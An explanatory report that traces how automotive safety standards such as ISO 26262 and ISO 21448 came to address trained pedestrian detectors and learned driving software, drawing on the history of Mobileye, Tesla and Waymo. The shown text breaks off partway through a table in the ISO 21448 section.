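# How road-vehicle safety standards caught up with machine learning, and what this suggests for frontier AI

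## Safety standards, learned driving software and how the two meet

A technical safety standard sets out how to design, test or document a product so that it does not put people at unreasonable risk. Carmakers use such standards for wiring, brakes and airbags. They also sell cars in which some of the software is trained on data. In training, a computer adjusts the software until it picks out pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings in a large set of example images. Standards for this kind of software are much newer than the software itself.

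Four documents matter most here. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Its software volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), leaves out "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the risk that remains when nothing has broken but the specification or the performance falls short. Engineers abbreviate this subject to SOTIF. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a self-driving vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside production vehicles, chiefly machine learning, the family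 of methods that fit software to data.

### Who writes standards, and why anyone follows them

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines a standard as a document from a recognised body that is voluntary to follow, and a "technical regulation" as a document that is mandatory to follow. The two may have identical wording but differ in who adopted them and with what authority.

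The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committee 22 handles road vehicles, and subcommittee 32 within it (TC 22/SC 32) covers electrical and electronic components, functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates. ISO lists 38 participating members and 14 observers in the subcommittee, which has a Japanese secretariat. Working groups of experts draft the standards. Group 8 works on functional safety, group 13 on driving automation and group 14 on safety and AI, while others cover fuses, cables and ignition equipment. According to JSAE, the Japanese society of automotive engineers, this structure dates from 2015, when ISO reorganised the parent committee, partly because electronics and software had opened a gap between its mature and growing fields. Each country prepares its own position, and in Britain a committee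 of BSI, the national standards body, does this. BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles* lists the working groups that the British committee follows.

Two American publishers work outside this system of national votes. UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit, publishes UL 4600. SAE International, a society of engineers, publishes the vocabulary of driving automation. It also sends people to SC 32's working groups as a liaison organisation, which can help with drafting but cannot propose new projects.

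None of these bodies can make anyone comply with its standards, so any force a standard has comes from someone else. ISO (2019) tells its own committees that its documents are voluntary and may not even instruct readers to obey the law.

Contracts are the plainest case, because a carmaker that buys a brake controller can make conformity with ISO 26262 a term of the purchase. The supplier must then conform to the standard, just as it must deliver on time. *Can ISO standards be referenced in international business contracts?* (Kalia, 2025) recommends that business contracts in general cite ISO standards wherever they apply.

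After an injury, a claimant who alleges carelessness in court has to show what a careful manufacturer would have done, and a published standard is readily available evidence of that. Complying with the standard helps the defendant but does not necessarily settle the case. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper* liable for barges lost in a gale, although few tug operators then supplied the radio receivers that would have picked up the storm warning. The court reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a new device.

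Regulators can go further and write a standard into law. ANSI's *ISO IBR Standards* lists the ISO documents that the United States Code of Federal Regulations incorporates by reference, including one on the competence of testing laboratories. Public buyers can similarly require every bidder to conform to a standard, as IEEE's *ISO standards* notes.

All of this requires a published standard to cite, so a late standard has practical consequences. Until someone publishes one for trained pedestrian detectors, a company buying such a detector has to invent its own requirements, and a judge has to choose between expert witnesses.

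### From proposal to published standard

ISO shares its rulebook with its sister body for electrical engineering, the IEC. The current edition, from ISO/IEC (2026), is newer than the automotive projects of the past fifteen years, which ran under earlier limits, but the order of the main stages is the familiar one:

1. Proposal. A national body, or another party with the right to do so, proposes a project, and members normally vote on it for 12 weeks. It needs two-thirds of the participating members that vote and, in a committee as large as SC 32, a promise of experts from at least five of them. ISO then registers the project, a moment that ISO's system of stage codes marks as 20.00.
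2. Working draft. The experts write until they agree among themselves.
3. Committee draft. National bodies comment for eight to 16 weeks, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The chair decides when there is consensus, which means the absence of sustained opposition from any important interest and does not require unanimity.
4. Enquiry ballot. National bodies vote for 12 weeks on a Draft International Standard. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
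5. Publication. If the draft needs technical changes after the enquiry, a final six-week ballot normally comes first. ISO then publishes within six weeks.
6. Review. Within five years of a first edition the committee must confirm, revise or withdraw it. A confirmation can hold for up to 12 years.

An optional preliminary stage may come before these stages, for subjects such as emerging technologies that are not yet mature enough for a project with target dates. It can last 24 months and does not count towards the project's time limit, so the experts may have first met well before the project was registered.

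The limit is 36 months from registration to the final ballot, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. Under earlier rules, committees chose between tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months to publication (ISO, 2020). At their default lengths, the committee-draft consultation and the enquiry ballot take a total of 20 weeks, about an eighth of the current 36-month limit. Committees spend the rest of the time writing, working through comments and waiting for the next meeting, so shorter ballots alone would not speed up standards much.

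Committees in a hurry have another option, which is to publish a lesser kind of document.

| Document | Purpose | Can it contain requirements? | Vote to publish | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Settled agreement on a subject | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No maximum |
| Technical Specification (TS) | A subject still under development, or one without enough agreement for a full standard | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes | No maximum |
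| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | An urgent market need | Yes | Simple majority of participating members' votes | Six years, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Report (TR) | Information and background | No | Simple majority of participating members' votes | No maximum |

After the decision to start, the only compulsory step for a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is an eight-week ballot, but a PAS has a short life. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, so under the current rules it must become another type of document by the end of 2030 or lapse. BSI already lists two parts of a full ISO 8800 at the proposal stage. The same page says public comment on parts 7, 8 and 9 of the next ISO 26262 starts on 14 October 2026, and lists a 2025 Technical Specification on the safety of automated driving, ISO/TS 5083. ISO/IEC's Technical Report *Artificial intelligence — Functional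 safety and AI systems* (2024) surveys risk factors and methods for AI in safety functions across industries, but contains no requirements.

### How a trained detector differs from hand-written code

Some cars have a camera behind the windscreen and a program that decides whether a patch of the image shows a pedestrian. An engineer who writes this program by hand has to state what a pedestrian looks like, for example an upright shape two to four times as tall as it is wide, with a rounded top. Each condition is a line of code that a colleague can read and dispute, and a tester can check that the program obeys it. But these conditions can miss people who are sitting, crouching, pushing prams or standing half hidden behind parked vans.

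To train a detector instead, engineers collect a great many images and pay people to mark the pedestrians in them. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with up to millions of adjustable numbers called weights, turns each image patch *x* into a score *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1. Training searches for weights that make the average error over the *N* examples small:

(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

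Here *yᵢ* is the human label for example *i* (1 for a pedestrian, 0 for anything else) and *L* measures how far the score is from the label. In the car, the software treats any patch scoring above a threshold, perhaps 0.5, as a pedestrian.

No line of the finished program defines a pedestrian. The code multiplies and adds, and with different weights it could sort fruit. A reviewer could read all of it and find no mistake. The behaviour comes from the examples, so a gap in the examples can become a gap in the behaviour. If hardly any of the images show wheelchair users, the network may give a wheelchair user a score of 0.3, too low for the car to brake. This error involves no fault, because the camera and processor worked and the program ran as its programmers intended. Engineers could lower the threshold to 0.2, but the car would then also brake for some shadows and signposts, endangering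 whoever is driving behind.

Average error rates can also mislead. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, and the camera takes 30 frames a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten consecutive frames, a third of a second, would be 0.01 to the tenth power, which is negligible. But the coat or posture that caused the miss in one frame is still there in the next, so misses come in runs and the real chance is much higher.

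Even before machine learning, vehicle systems could make errors without having a fault. For example, a hand-written radar program can mistake a steel bridge for an obstacle. Training makes such errors harder to foresee, because nobody can tell from a detector's weights which people it will overlook.

Learned perception is software trained to detect and classify what a vehicle's sensors pick up. A learned driving policy is software trained to choose the vehicle's path or controls. Engineers call the policy end-to-end when one trained system does everything from processing sensor data to choosing the path or controls.

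### Levels of automation

How much an error matters depends on whether a human is supposed to catch it, and SAE's J3016 sorts driving features by how they divide the work between human and system. At level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency. A level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a level 2 feature does both while the driver watches the road. These are driver assistance features. From level 3 upwards the feature is an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task while engaged. At level 3 a person must take over on request. At level 4 the system brings the car to a safe state if nobody takes over, but it works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such limits. The levels describe who is responsible for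 what, not how safe a feature is, so a poor level 4 system can be more dangerous than a good level 2 one.

### What a safety case looks like

Developers can learn little about whether a trained component is safe by reading its code, so they need another way to justify trusting it. They usually use a safety case. A driverless shuttle on a campus serves here as a hypothetical example.

The claim is that the shuttle, at up to 30 km/h in daylight, will stop for a pedestrian standing in its path. The argument links that claim to measurable quantities. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers 8.3 metres a second. With half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it travels about 4 metres before the brakes engage and 7 more before it stops, or 11 in all. So the claim holds if the brakes perform as stated and the detector reliably finds pedestrians at, say, 25 metres. The evidence is a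 set of brake tests and the detector's results on several thousand recorded encounters with pedestrians on the campus.

Setting out the case this way lets a reviewer challenge a specific point. For example, a reviewer may notice that the team made all its recordings in summer, when nobody carried an umbrella. The measurements and arithmetic are correct, but the argument depends on the recordings resembling the street. The developer must then gather more evidence or limit the claim to dry weather.

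A standard could require such a case and let the developer choose the tests. This would be a goal-based requirement, which states what a developer must show. A prescriptive requirement specifies the method, design or test, such as a fixed braking trial with a dummy of a given size. Prescriptive rules are easier to check, but the people writing them need to know already which method works, and for trained software that was unclear for a long time.

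### The delay and the evidence for it

Cars with learned perception were on public roads years before any safety standard gave requirements for developing such perception systems. How long was the delay, and what caused it? Does it help predict how soon standards will arrive for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day?

Product records can date the first cars with trained detectors, and ISO's project records show when work on a standard began and ended. Together they separate the years with no project from the years of drafting, two delays with different remedies. Only the text of an older standard can show whether it already covered trained software without naming it. Legal texts show whether lawmakers waited for the standards. Crash investigations are easier to misread, because work on a standard published after a crash may have begun before it. Adoption records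 are needed because a published standard protects nobody until developers use it. China offers a comparison with a different way of organising work on standards, since the state leads it there.

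## When learned software reached the road

Carmakers advertise new functions, such as automatic braking for pedestrians, but seldom disclose whether engineers wrote the software by hand or trained it. Dating the arrival of trained software therefore requires both a launch date and a technical paper, talk or company statement that explains how the product works. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of vision software and chips for driver assistance, has disclosed an unusual amount, largely because its co-founder Amnon Shashua is also a computer science professor who lectures about its products. A rival that disclosed less may have sold a trained detector earlier, so most of the dates below mean "no later than", and a delay counted from them is a minimum.

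"First" also depends on the definition. Image classifiers, which are programs that assign images to categories, can learn from examples without being neural networks. Engineers trained such classifiers long before deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, became practical. A driverless car also doesn't necessarily contain more learned software than a car with a human driver. The table separates four events that are easy to confuse. Series cars are those in regular production for ordinary customers.

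| Event | Date | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers in series driver assistance | 2007 to 2010 | Launch dates are firm; the evidence of training is strongest for 2010 |
| Deep networks in series cars | October 2015 | Firm to the month |
| Driverless service open to the public | 8 October 2020 | Firm to the day |
| Learned driving policy in customers' cars | 2024 | Depends on Tesla's description of its own software, and on the definition |

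### Trained classifiers in driver assistance

Trained pedestrian detectors were running in test cars by the mid-1990s. In his introduction to *The Convergence of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Towards Enabling Autonomous Driving* (Shashua, 2017), Tomaso Poggio of MIT recalled one that his group trained with Daimler-Benz in 1995. They used about 2,000 images of pedestrians and ran the classifier on a computer in the boot of a Mercedes. The group was very happy with its error rate of one every three frames, or about ten errors a second.

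Mobileye's detector of 2004 was much closer to a product. Shashua, Gdalyahu and Hayun, in *Pedestrian Detection for Driving Assistance Systems*, described software for a series-production sensor, which they were already moving onto the company's own chip, the EyeQ. A filter first picked out about 75 patches per frame that might contain a person. The software shrank or enlarged each patch to 12 by 36 pixels, divided it into nine overlapping regions and described each region with 32 numbers, *x*, that record the strength and direction of changes in brightness. Training then looked for the 32 weights *w* that made this quantity as small as possible:

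α‖*w*‖² + Σ (*yᵢ* − *w*·*xᵢ*)²

Here *yᵢ* is 1 for a pedestrian and −1 for anything else. The sum penalises wrong scores. The first term keeps the weights small so that the classifier is less likely to fit the quirks of its examples, and the constant α sets the strength of this effect. The engineers manually sorted the training images into nine groups by pose and lighting and repeated the procedure for each group, which gave 117 rough scores per patch. A second trained stage, AdaBoost, combined these scores into one decision. It was trained in rounds, each focusing on the examples that earlier rounds had got wrong.

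The training set had 54,282 examples, roughly half of them pedestrians, from 50 hours of driving in places including Japan, Munich, Detroit and Israel. On 15,244 test examples, at the setting the engineers chose, the classifier found 93.5% of the pedestrians and raised a false alarm on 8% of the other patches. At 75 patches a frame, that is about six false alarms per frame. Shashua and his colleagues concluded that no system could rely on single frames, so they added another trained classifier that checked several frames for a walking gait, sideways motion and consistent detection.

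Volvo launched the S60 with Mobileye's pedestrian detection in May 2010, according to the slides of Shashua's 2015 talk, *Computer vision, wearable computing and the future of transportation*. Mobileye could have changed the classifier in the preceding six years, and according to the 2004 paper, the system still fell short of production even for daylight and normal weather. But returning to hand-written descriptions of pedestrians would have been a strange choice for a company that had just shown the advantages of training, so it is safe to treat the S60 as a car with learned perception.

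The evidence for 2007 is weaker. That year BMW, General Motors and Volvo put Mobileye's first products into production cars, with functions such as lane departure warning and vehicle detection that combined camera and radar. Lane markings can be detected with hand-written geometry. Vehicle detection was more likely to involve training, since Mobileye's research already used classifiers for vehicles and pedestrians, but the launch date doesn't show whether the production systems did too. Traffic sign recognition followed in 2008. The earliest plausible year is 2007, and the best-supported is 2010.

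Engineers who evaluated Mobileye's products for carmakers knew about trained detectors well before the public could buy them. Mobileye had started work on pedestrian detection in 2002, and five to seven years usually passed between its first contact with a carmaker and series production.

Over the following years cars also came to rely more on the camera. In the 2007 cars it supplemented a radar. In 2011 camera-only systems began to give collision warnings, and in 2013 they could brake to avoid crashes at up to 30 km/h. By 2015 they could brake fully and avoid crashes at about 70 to 80 km/h. Without a radar to check against, a mistake by the camera's software was more likely to affect the braking.

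Shashua told an MIT audience in the summer of 2015 that cost had driven this change. American regulators wanted carmakers to offer both lane departure warning, which needs a camera, and forward collision warning, which until then had needed a radar. A camera that did both jobs saved the price of the radar. Safety ratings then led carmakers to fit the cameras in more models, because a car needed automatic braking to earn the top score. Mobileye shipped about one million chips, one per car, from 2007 to 2012, then 1.3 million in 2013, 2.7 million in 2014 and roughly 2.5 million in the first half of 2015. Shashua had a commercial interest in praising the regulators, but the figures fit his explanation. Public bodies rewarded the software's performance in braking trials, but no standard yet covered how to train it.

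### Deep networks in series cars

Deep networks went from a research result to a product within about three years. In 2012 one won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's best entry. Shashua's 2015 slides list the obstacles to using such networks in cars. The networks had up to about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, needed huge training sets and were not designed to run in real time.

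Mobileye nevertheless had two such networks ready. The first, which it called semantic free space, labels every pixel of the image as road or not road and identifies what lies at the edge, such as a kerb, a barrier or the side of a vehicle. Shashua showed a street where the pavement was the same colour as the road and the kerb was only a centimetre or two high. The network still found the edge, which he put down to a parked car nearby that gave a clue to where the road ended. The second network, holistic path prediction, takes an image and returns the path the car should follow, even on roads without lane markings.

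Several statements, each incomplete, together leave little doubt that these functions reached customers' cars in October 2015. In his summer talk, Shashua said that Tesla's first test customers were already driving with hands-free steering on motorways, and he expected the other owners to get it within about a month. MIT CSAIL's *The Convergence of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Towards Enabling Autonomous Driving*, a notice for another of his talks, dates the series launch of Mobileye's technology as an "autopilot" feature to October 2015. On 3 November, Mobileye (2015) told investors that it had "recently released" both semantic free space and holistic path prediction, though it did not name the car. In March 2017, Shashua named the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot as a production system with free-space detection.

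This first Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that used a single forward camera and Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. Mobileye added the deep networks to code it had been writing for some 16 years, so the product also contained hand-written rules and older trained classifiers. Buyers could not tell which of the three had produced a given movement of the steering wheel.

The next chip, the EyeQ4, shows how such a product could still meet a safety standard. Mobileye announced that the chip would run deep networks on images from eight cameras at once, at 36 frames a second, and that its engineers had designed it to ISO 26262. The company planned series production for early 2018. ISO 26262 covered malfunctions of the chip but not how well the networks recognised pedestrians.

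### Driverless service open to the public

Several dates could mark when Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reached the road, and most of them come from Waymo itself. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a car with a top speed of 25 mph. Waymo (2020) calls this the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. In 2017 the company began a trial with selected riders in the Phoenix area. In late 2018 it launched a ride-hailing service there, Waymo One, but New Atlas reports that every car had a safety driver ready to take over.

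Waymo then removed its safety drivers gradually. From the summer of 2019 it carried a few hundred customers without them, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), and non-disclosure agreements barred these riders from discussing the experience publicly. In early 2020, 5 to 10% of rides by a selected group had no driver. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened the driverless service to the general public in Phoenix, starting with existing Waymo One members. Brasuell's *Waymo One Now Offering Fully Autonomous Rides to the General Public* (2020) quotes the company's plan to admit more people over the following weeks. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) specifies that no human was driving, either in the car or remotely.

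October 2020 is the right start date for a service that the public could use and talk about. It is less suitable for measuring risk to bystanders, because pedestrians were already crossing in front of driverless Waymo cars at least a year earlier, without having agreed to take part in a trial.

Specialists had expected all this to take longer. In March 2017, Shashua told an audience at MIT that cars would not be driving without someone behind the wheel in 2021. By early 2021, Waymo's public driverless service was already a few months old. Anyone who had scheduled work on a standard by that forecast would have started too late.

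Waymo's dates are also weak evidence about the use of learned software. Shashua said that the first Google cars detected other road users with a laser scanner, took the road layout from a detailed prerecorded map and used a camera only for traffic lights. He was describing a competitor's method that he thought was wrong, so his account may be unflattering. But if it is roughly right, an early driverless prototype may have relied less on learned vision than an ordinary family car of 2015.

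### Learned driving policy in customers' cars

The first learned policy in customers' cars has the least certain date of the four events. Mobileye's 2015 path network qualifies if the term is taken literally, because it was a trained system that went from a camera image to a path. That would put the first learned policy in the same year as the first deep networks. Shashua, however, counted finding where the road leads as perception. By driving policy he meant negotiation with other road users, for example over who goes first when two streams of traffic merge, and in 2017 he said that developers hardly used machine learning for that.

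He explained that a perception system's misjudging an image doesn't change the street, so developers can record their data once and train on it repeatedly. But when a car changes how it merges, the drivers around it react differently. The old recordings then no longer show what would happen, so each new version of the driving policy needs new data. Crashes matter most and are rare, so the amount of data needed becomes very large.

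Mobileye responded by limiting what the software learns. A hand-written mathematical model would rule out collisions, and training would only shape what Shashua called the "desires", such as reaching the left lane before the exit. Mobileye ran 100,000 simulated trials of eight cars merging. None ended in a collision, and in 200 of them a car failed to reach its lane. Because the model was built to rule out collisions, Shashua said that one would have meant a bug. The trials could therefore test the code, but not whether real drivers behave as the model assumes. Such a system is also hard to classify, since its policy is partly learned and partly written by hand.

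Mobileye and Tesla parted in 2016. In 2024 Tesla gave customers driver assistance software that it describes as end-to-end, which would mean that the software learned to negotiate with other traffic as well as to perceive it. The release year is certain, but outsiders cannot inspect how much hand-written code still surrounds the network. Even so, 2024 is the most useful date for the arrival of a fully learned driving policy, though anyone who counts the path network of 2015 would choose that year instead.

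### How many of these vehicles are on the road

California has the best figures on driverless service, because its public utilities regulator collects data from operators. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, its busiest month there so far. That is roughly 357,000 rides a week. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so a count of rides understates how often other road users meet them.

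Fleet sizes are less certain, since Waymo does not publish exact numbers for each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates for the 13 metropolitan regions where Waymo ran a commercial service on 1 September 2026. The largest fleets were in San Francisco, with more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles, with more than 900, and Phoenix, with more than 500. The ten largest fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars. About 51,000 California rides a day, spread over some 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, come to 24 rides per car, or one an hour around the clock. That is busy but possible, so the estimates are at least of the right order of magnitude. The service area is still growing, and in late October Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported an expansion across the Bay Area, Los Angeles, San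 Diego, Nashville and Orlando within a single week.

Driver assistance is far more common, though the best count is old. Mobileye had shipped about 7.5 million chips by the middle of 2015, about 2,000 times the number of vehicles in Waymo's estimated 2026 fleet, and it was only one supplier. Some of the cars that used these chips only warned their drivers, and some may have used little trained software. Even so, most of the public's early contact with learned perception came through ordinary camera-equipped cars with human drivers.

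## What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 say about machine learning

ISO 26262 was first published in 2011, a year after Volvo's pedestrian detector reached customers. It was the main safety standard for automotive software when deep networks reached customers in 2015. ISO 21448 followed in 2019, initially as a publicly available specification (PAS). Both standards apply to cars with learned perception, but neither sets binding requirements for how to train it. Several research groups have examined which parts of the standards fit trained software.

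### From a hazard to a list of software methods

ISO 26262 starts with the vehicle and reaches the code much later. A team lists the ways in which a function could malfunction, pairs each with driving situations in which someone could get hurt, and rates every pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that may well be fatal.
- Exposure runs from E1, a very unlikely situation, to E4, one that takes up more than a tenth of driving time.
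- Controllability runs from C1, where nearly everyone involved could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten could.

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The standard lists the levels in a table, but adding up the class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

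Suppose a memory fault makes a car brake fully at 120 km/h on a motorway, with another vehicle one second, or 33 metres, behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and both vehicles brake at 8 metres per second squared, the second hits the first while travelling about 43 km/h faster. The second vehicle may be a lorry, so the team rates severity as S3. Close following is common on motorways, so exposure is E4, and few drivers could avoid this collision, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. Another team might argue for S2, which would give ASIL C.

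The team can also change the design by adding a separate limiter that stops the braking after one second. The car then loses only 29 km/h, and the driver behind, reacting as before, is still about 21 metres away when the two cars reach the same speed. Collisions become rarer and slower, so the team might choose S2 and C2, which brings the total to 8, or ASIL B. But the limiter would also cut short the braking for a real pedestrian.

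A failure to brake for that pedestrian gets a lower rating as long as a driver is watching the road and can brake instead. A possibly fatal collision (S3) in a rare situation (E2) that nearly any driver could prevent (C1) adds up to 6, which is below ASIL A. Without a driver, C1 becomes C3, and the same failure reaches ASIL B. In driver assistance, the method therefore gives engineers more reason to prevent false braking than to prevent missed pedestrians. The method also doesn't apply when a working detector gives a pedestrian a low score, because nothing has malfunctioned.

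The team next writes a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the car must not brake hard without cause". The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, and so do the requirements that engineers derive from it for the system, hardware and software. Part 6, the software volume, contains tables of methods for designing, coding and testing, which rate each method at each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended or neither. For handling errors, falling back to a reduced function is highly recommended at ASIL C and D, and running an independent system in parallel is highly recommended only at ASIL D. A company may substitute its own method if it gives reasons.

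A higher ASIL thus demands more rigorous work. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that it does not set a lower error rate for the software. The principle behind Part 6 is that careful development leaves few enough faults. With a trained detector, by contrast, developers can measure the error rate on test images but have little to inspect during development.

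### Which methods fit a neural network

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 software methods in Part 6 of the standard's first edition. Of these, 34 apply to single software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. The researchers assumed that a carmaker would use machine learning only inside units, and they sorted the 34 methods by whether they would still work in units that use it.

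Some of the methods work unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a closed box. A tester can feed extreme inputs to a network as to any other program, or break some of its connections to see how the car responds. Other methods need adapting. One is the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, which achieves little when the behaviour depends on the network's weights. About 40% of the methods, or some 14 of the 34, do not apply at all. One of these forbids using the same variable name for two things, and a trained network has no equivalent of variable names. Many of the highly recommended methods carry over, but mainly at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake.

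The sorting involves judgement. Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, started from the same list but looked only at ASIL D, for which the standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 methods. They reported that seven of the 27 need adapting, and they read others more generously than the Waterloo group's examples suggest. They argued that rules such as initialising every variable make any unit easier to understand, including one with machine learning. Both readings are defensible, since the ordinary code that runs a network has variables to initialise, but initialising them correctly does not ensure that the network's weights are useful.

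Branch coverage illustrates the problem. A branch is a point where a program can take one of two paths, and testers of safety-critical code try to exercise every branch. The two functional-safety experts whom Henriksson and his colleagues interviewed thought that existing tools could handle this for a network. They probably can, but the result means little because a network puts every image through much the same multiplications and additions. A handful of photographs may therefore cover all the branches without showing whether the network can recognise a wheelchair user. The study concluded that branch coverage is irrelevant for a network, and that testers should instead measure how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

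Salay and Czarnecki put numbers on the damage in their 2018 report. They separated two conditions that hand-written software usually meets. The first is a complete specification to check the program against, and the second is a program that people can read. For each ASIL they then calculated the share of methods that survive when one of these is missing:

*S* = Σ *C*(*m*) *R*(*m*) / Σ *R*(*m*)

Here *R*(*m*) is 2 if the standard highly recommends method *m* and 1 if it merely recommends it, and *C*(*m*) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't. With two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, of which only the last survives, the score would be 1/5, or 0.2. These are the averages over the four ASILs:

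| What the developers have | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| A readable program but no specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification but no readable program | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural pedestrian detector lacks both, so its scores cannot exceed the lower figure in each column. At most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods, by weight, remain. Track tests would change little, but most of the checks that normally come before them would be lost.

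The 2017 paper also identified five areas in which machine learning conflicts with the standard or needs separate treatment:

| Area | Difficulty | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Drivers may stop watching because the car seems competent, although nothing has malfunctioned | Widen the definition of a hazard |
| Faults | Mistakes can lie in the training data, the network's layout or the learning procedure | Require tools that look for such mistakes |
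| Training sets | Examples take the place of a complete specification | Accept partial specifications, and set requirements for the data |
| End-to-end learning | The system has no stable parts to examine one by one | Do not encourage it |
| Software methods | Many presuppose hand-written code | State the purpose of a method instead of its details |

Training sets are the hardest case because Part 6 assumes that engineers can specify fully what a component should do and then check each stage of the work against that specification. Nobody can write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, so Salay and his colleagues suggested collecting whatever partial rules are available. For instance, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so the software can reject any taller detection. They doubted that more data alone could make errors rare enough for a high ASIL, and recommended backups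 such as a second detector with a different design and different training images.

They also advised against end-to-end learning. Retraining such a system on slightly different data can completely rearrange its internal structure, so an assessor who has understood one version may know little about the next. Seven years later, Tesla gave its customers software that it described as end-to-end.

SAE published a version of the paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2018), in April 2018. Automotive engineers could read the criticism eight months before the second edition of ISO 26262 came out, though the edition's text was probably close to final by April.

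### What safety engineers reported

A standard's text can show gaps in its requirements, but not what engineers did about them. A supplier may have checked its training images carefully even though no standard required it, or neglected tests that plainly applied. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) gives somewhat more direct evidence of practice. It draws on a review of 64 research papers, a survey of 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, and six workshops with Swedish industry, including car and lorry makers.

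The workshop participants struggled to decide whether a deep network is a software unit or a larger component, and whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 sets numerical targets. They also struggled to define full test coverage of a network and to choose which measure of accuracy belongs in its requirements. An engineer who wants to comply has to answer such questions before starting, and two companies could reasonably answer them differently.

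In the survey, 29 of the 49 respondents agreed that their organisations found features based on machine learning particularly hard to verify, and ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The respondents were a convenience sample, mostly from Europe. Only 20 worked mainly on cars, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Their answers cannot show how Mobileye or Tesla worked, but they suggest that many safety engineers had no settled method two years after deep networks reached customers.

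The literature review makes it harder to blame the delay on novelty. It found 29 papers from 2002 to 2007, mostly on neural networks in aircraft flight controls, and a second wave of 25 from 2013 to 2016, mostly on cars. Aerospace engineers had worked on verifying neural networks for years before carmakers faced the problem, although those networks were not the deep ones later used in cars. None of the solutions in the 64 papers addressed the largest gap, which was how to write requirements for what a network should learn.

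Borg and his colleagues regarded some delay as inevitable, because a safety standard records the best available practice, which somebody has to develop first. Salay and his co-authors had proposed amending ISO 26262, but Borg's group expected that only new standards could close the gap.

### What the 2018 edition changed

ISO largely took the second route. The 2018 edition extended ISO 26262 to motorcycles, lorries and buses and added Part 11, on semiconductors. It also required safety teams to keep in contact with cybersecurity teams. The clauses of Part 6 still cover software safety requirements, architecture, unit design, unit verification and testing, and none has machine learning in its title. The standard still does not cover nominal performance.

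A member of the ISO 26262 working group confirmed in Semiconductor Engineering that the edition does not address the safety problems peculiar to autonomous systems with neural networks, and that the committee had left these to ISO 21448. He also recalled that when he joined in 2013, the common view was that if the automation went wrong, a light would flash or a beeper would sound and the driver would take over. People who expected the driver to correct the system's mistakes had little reason to write requirements for perception.

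ISO exempted systems that were in production or under development when the edition was published, so even a thorough chapter on machine learning would not have covered the detectors already on the road. ISO confirmed Part 6 of ISO 26262 without changes in 2024. A year later, *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (Iyenghar, 2025) proposed adding development phases for machine learning to the standard.

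### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the SOTIF project began while the committee was revising ISO 26262, when it became clear that a method built around failures needed a complement. ISO's 2021 draft of ISO 21448 notes that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe.

Take a car driving towards a low sun. Glare washes out part of the camera image, the detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.3, and the car doesn't brake. Every component has worked as designed. In the vocabulary of ISO 21448, the detector's weakness in glare is a functional insufficiency and the low sun is a triggering condition. The standard sorts such scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

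| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
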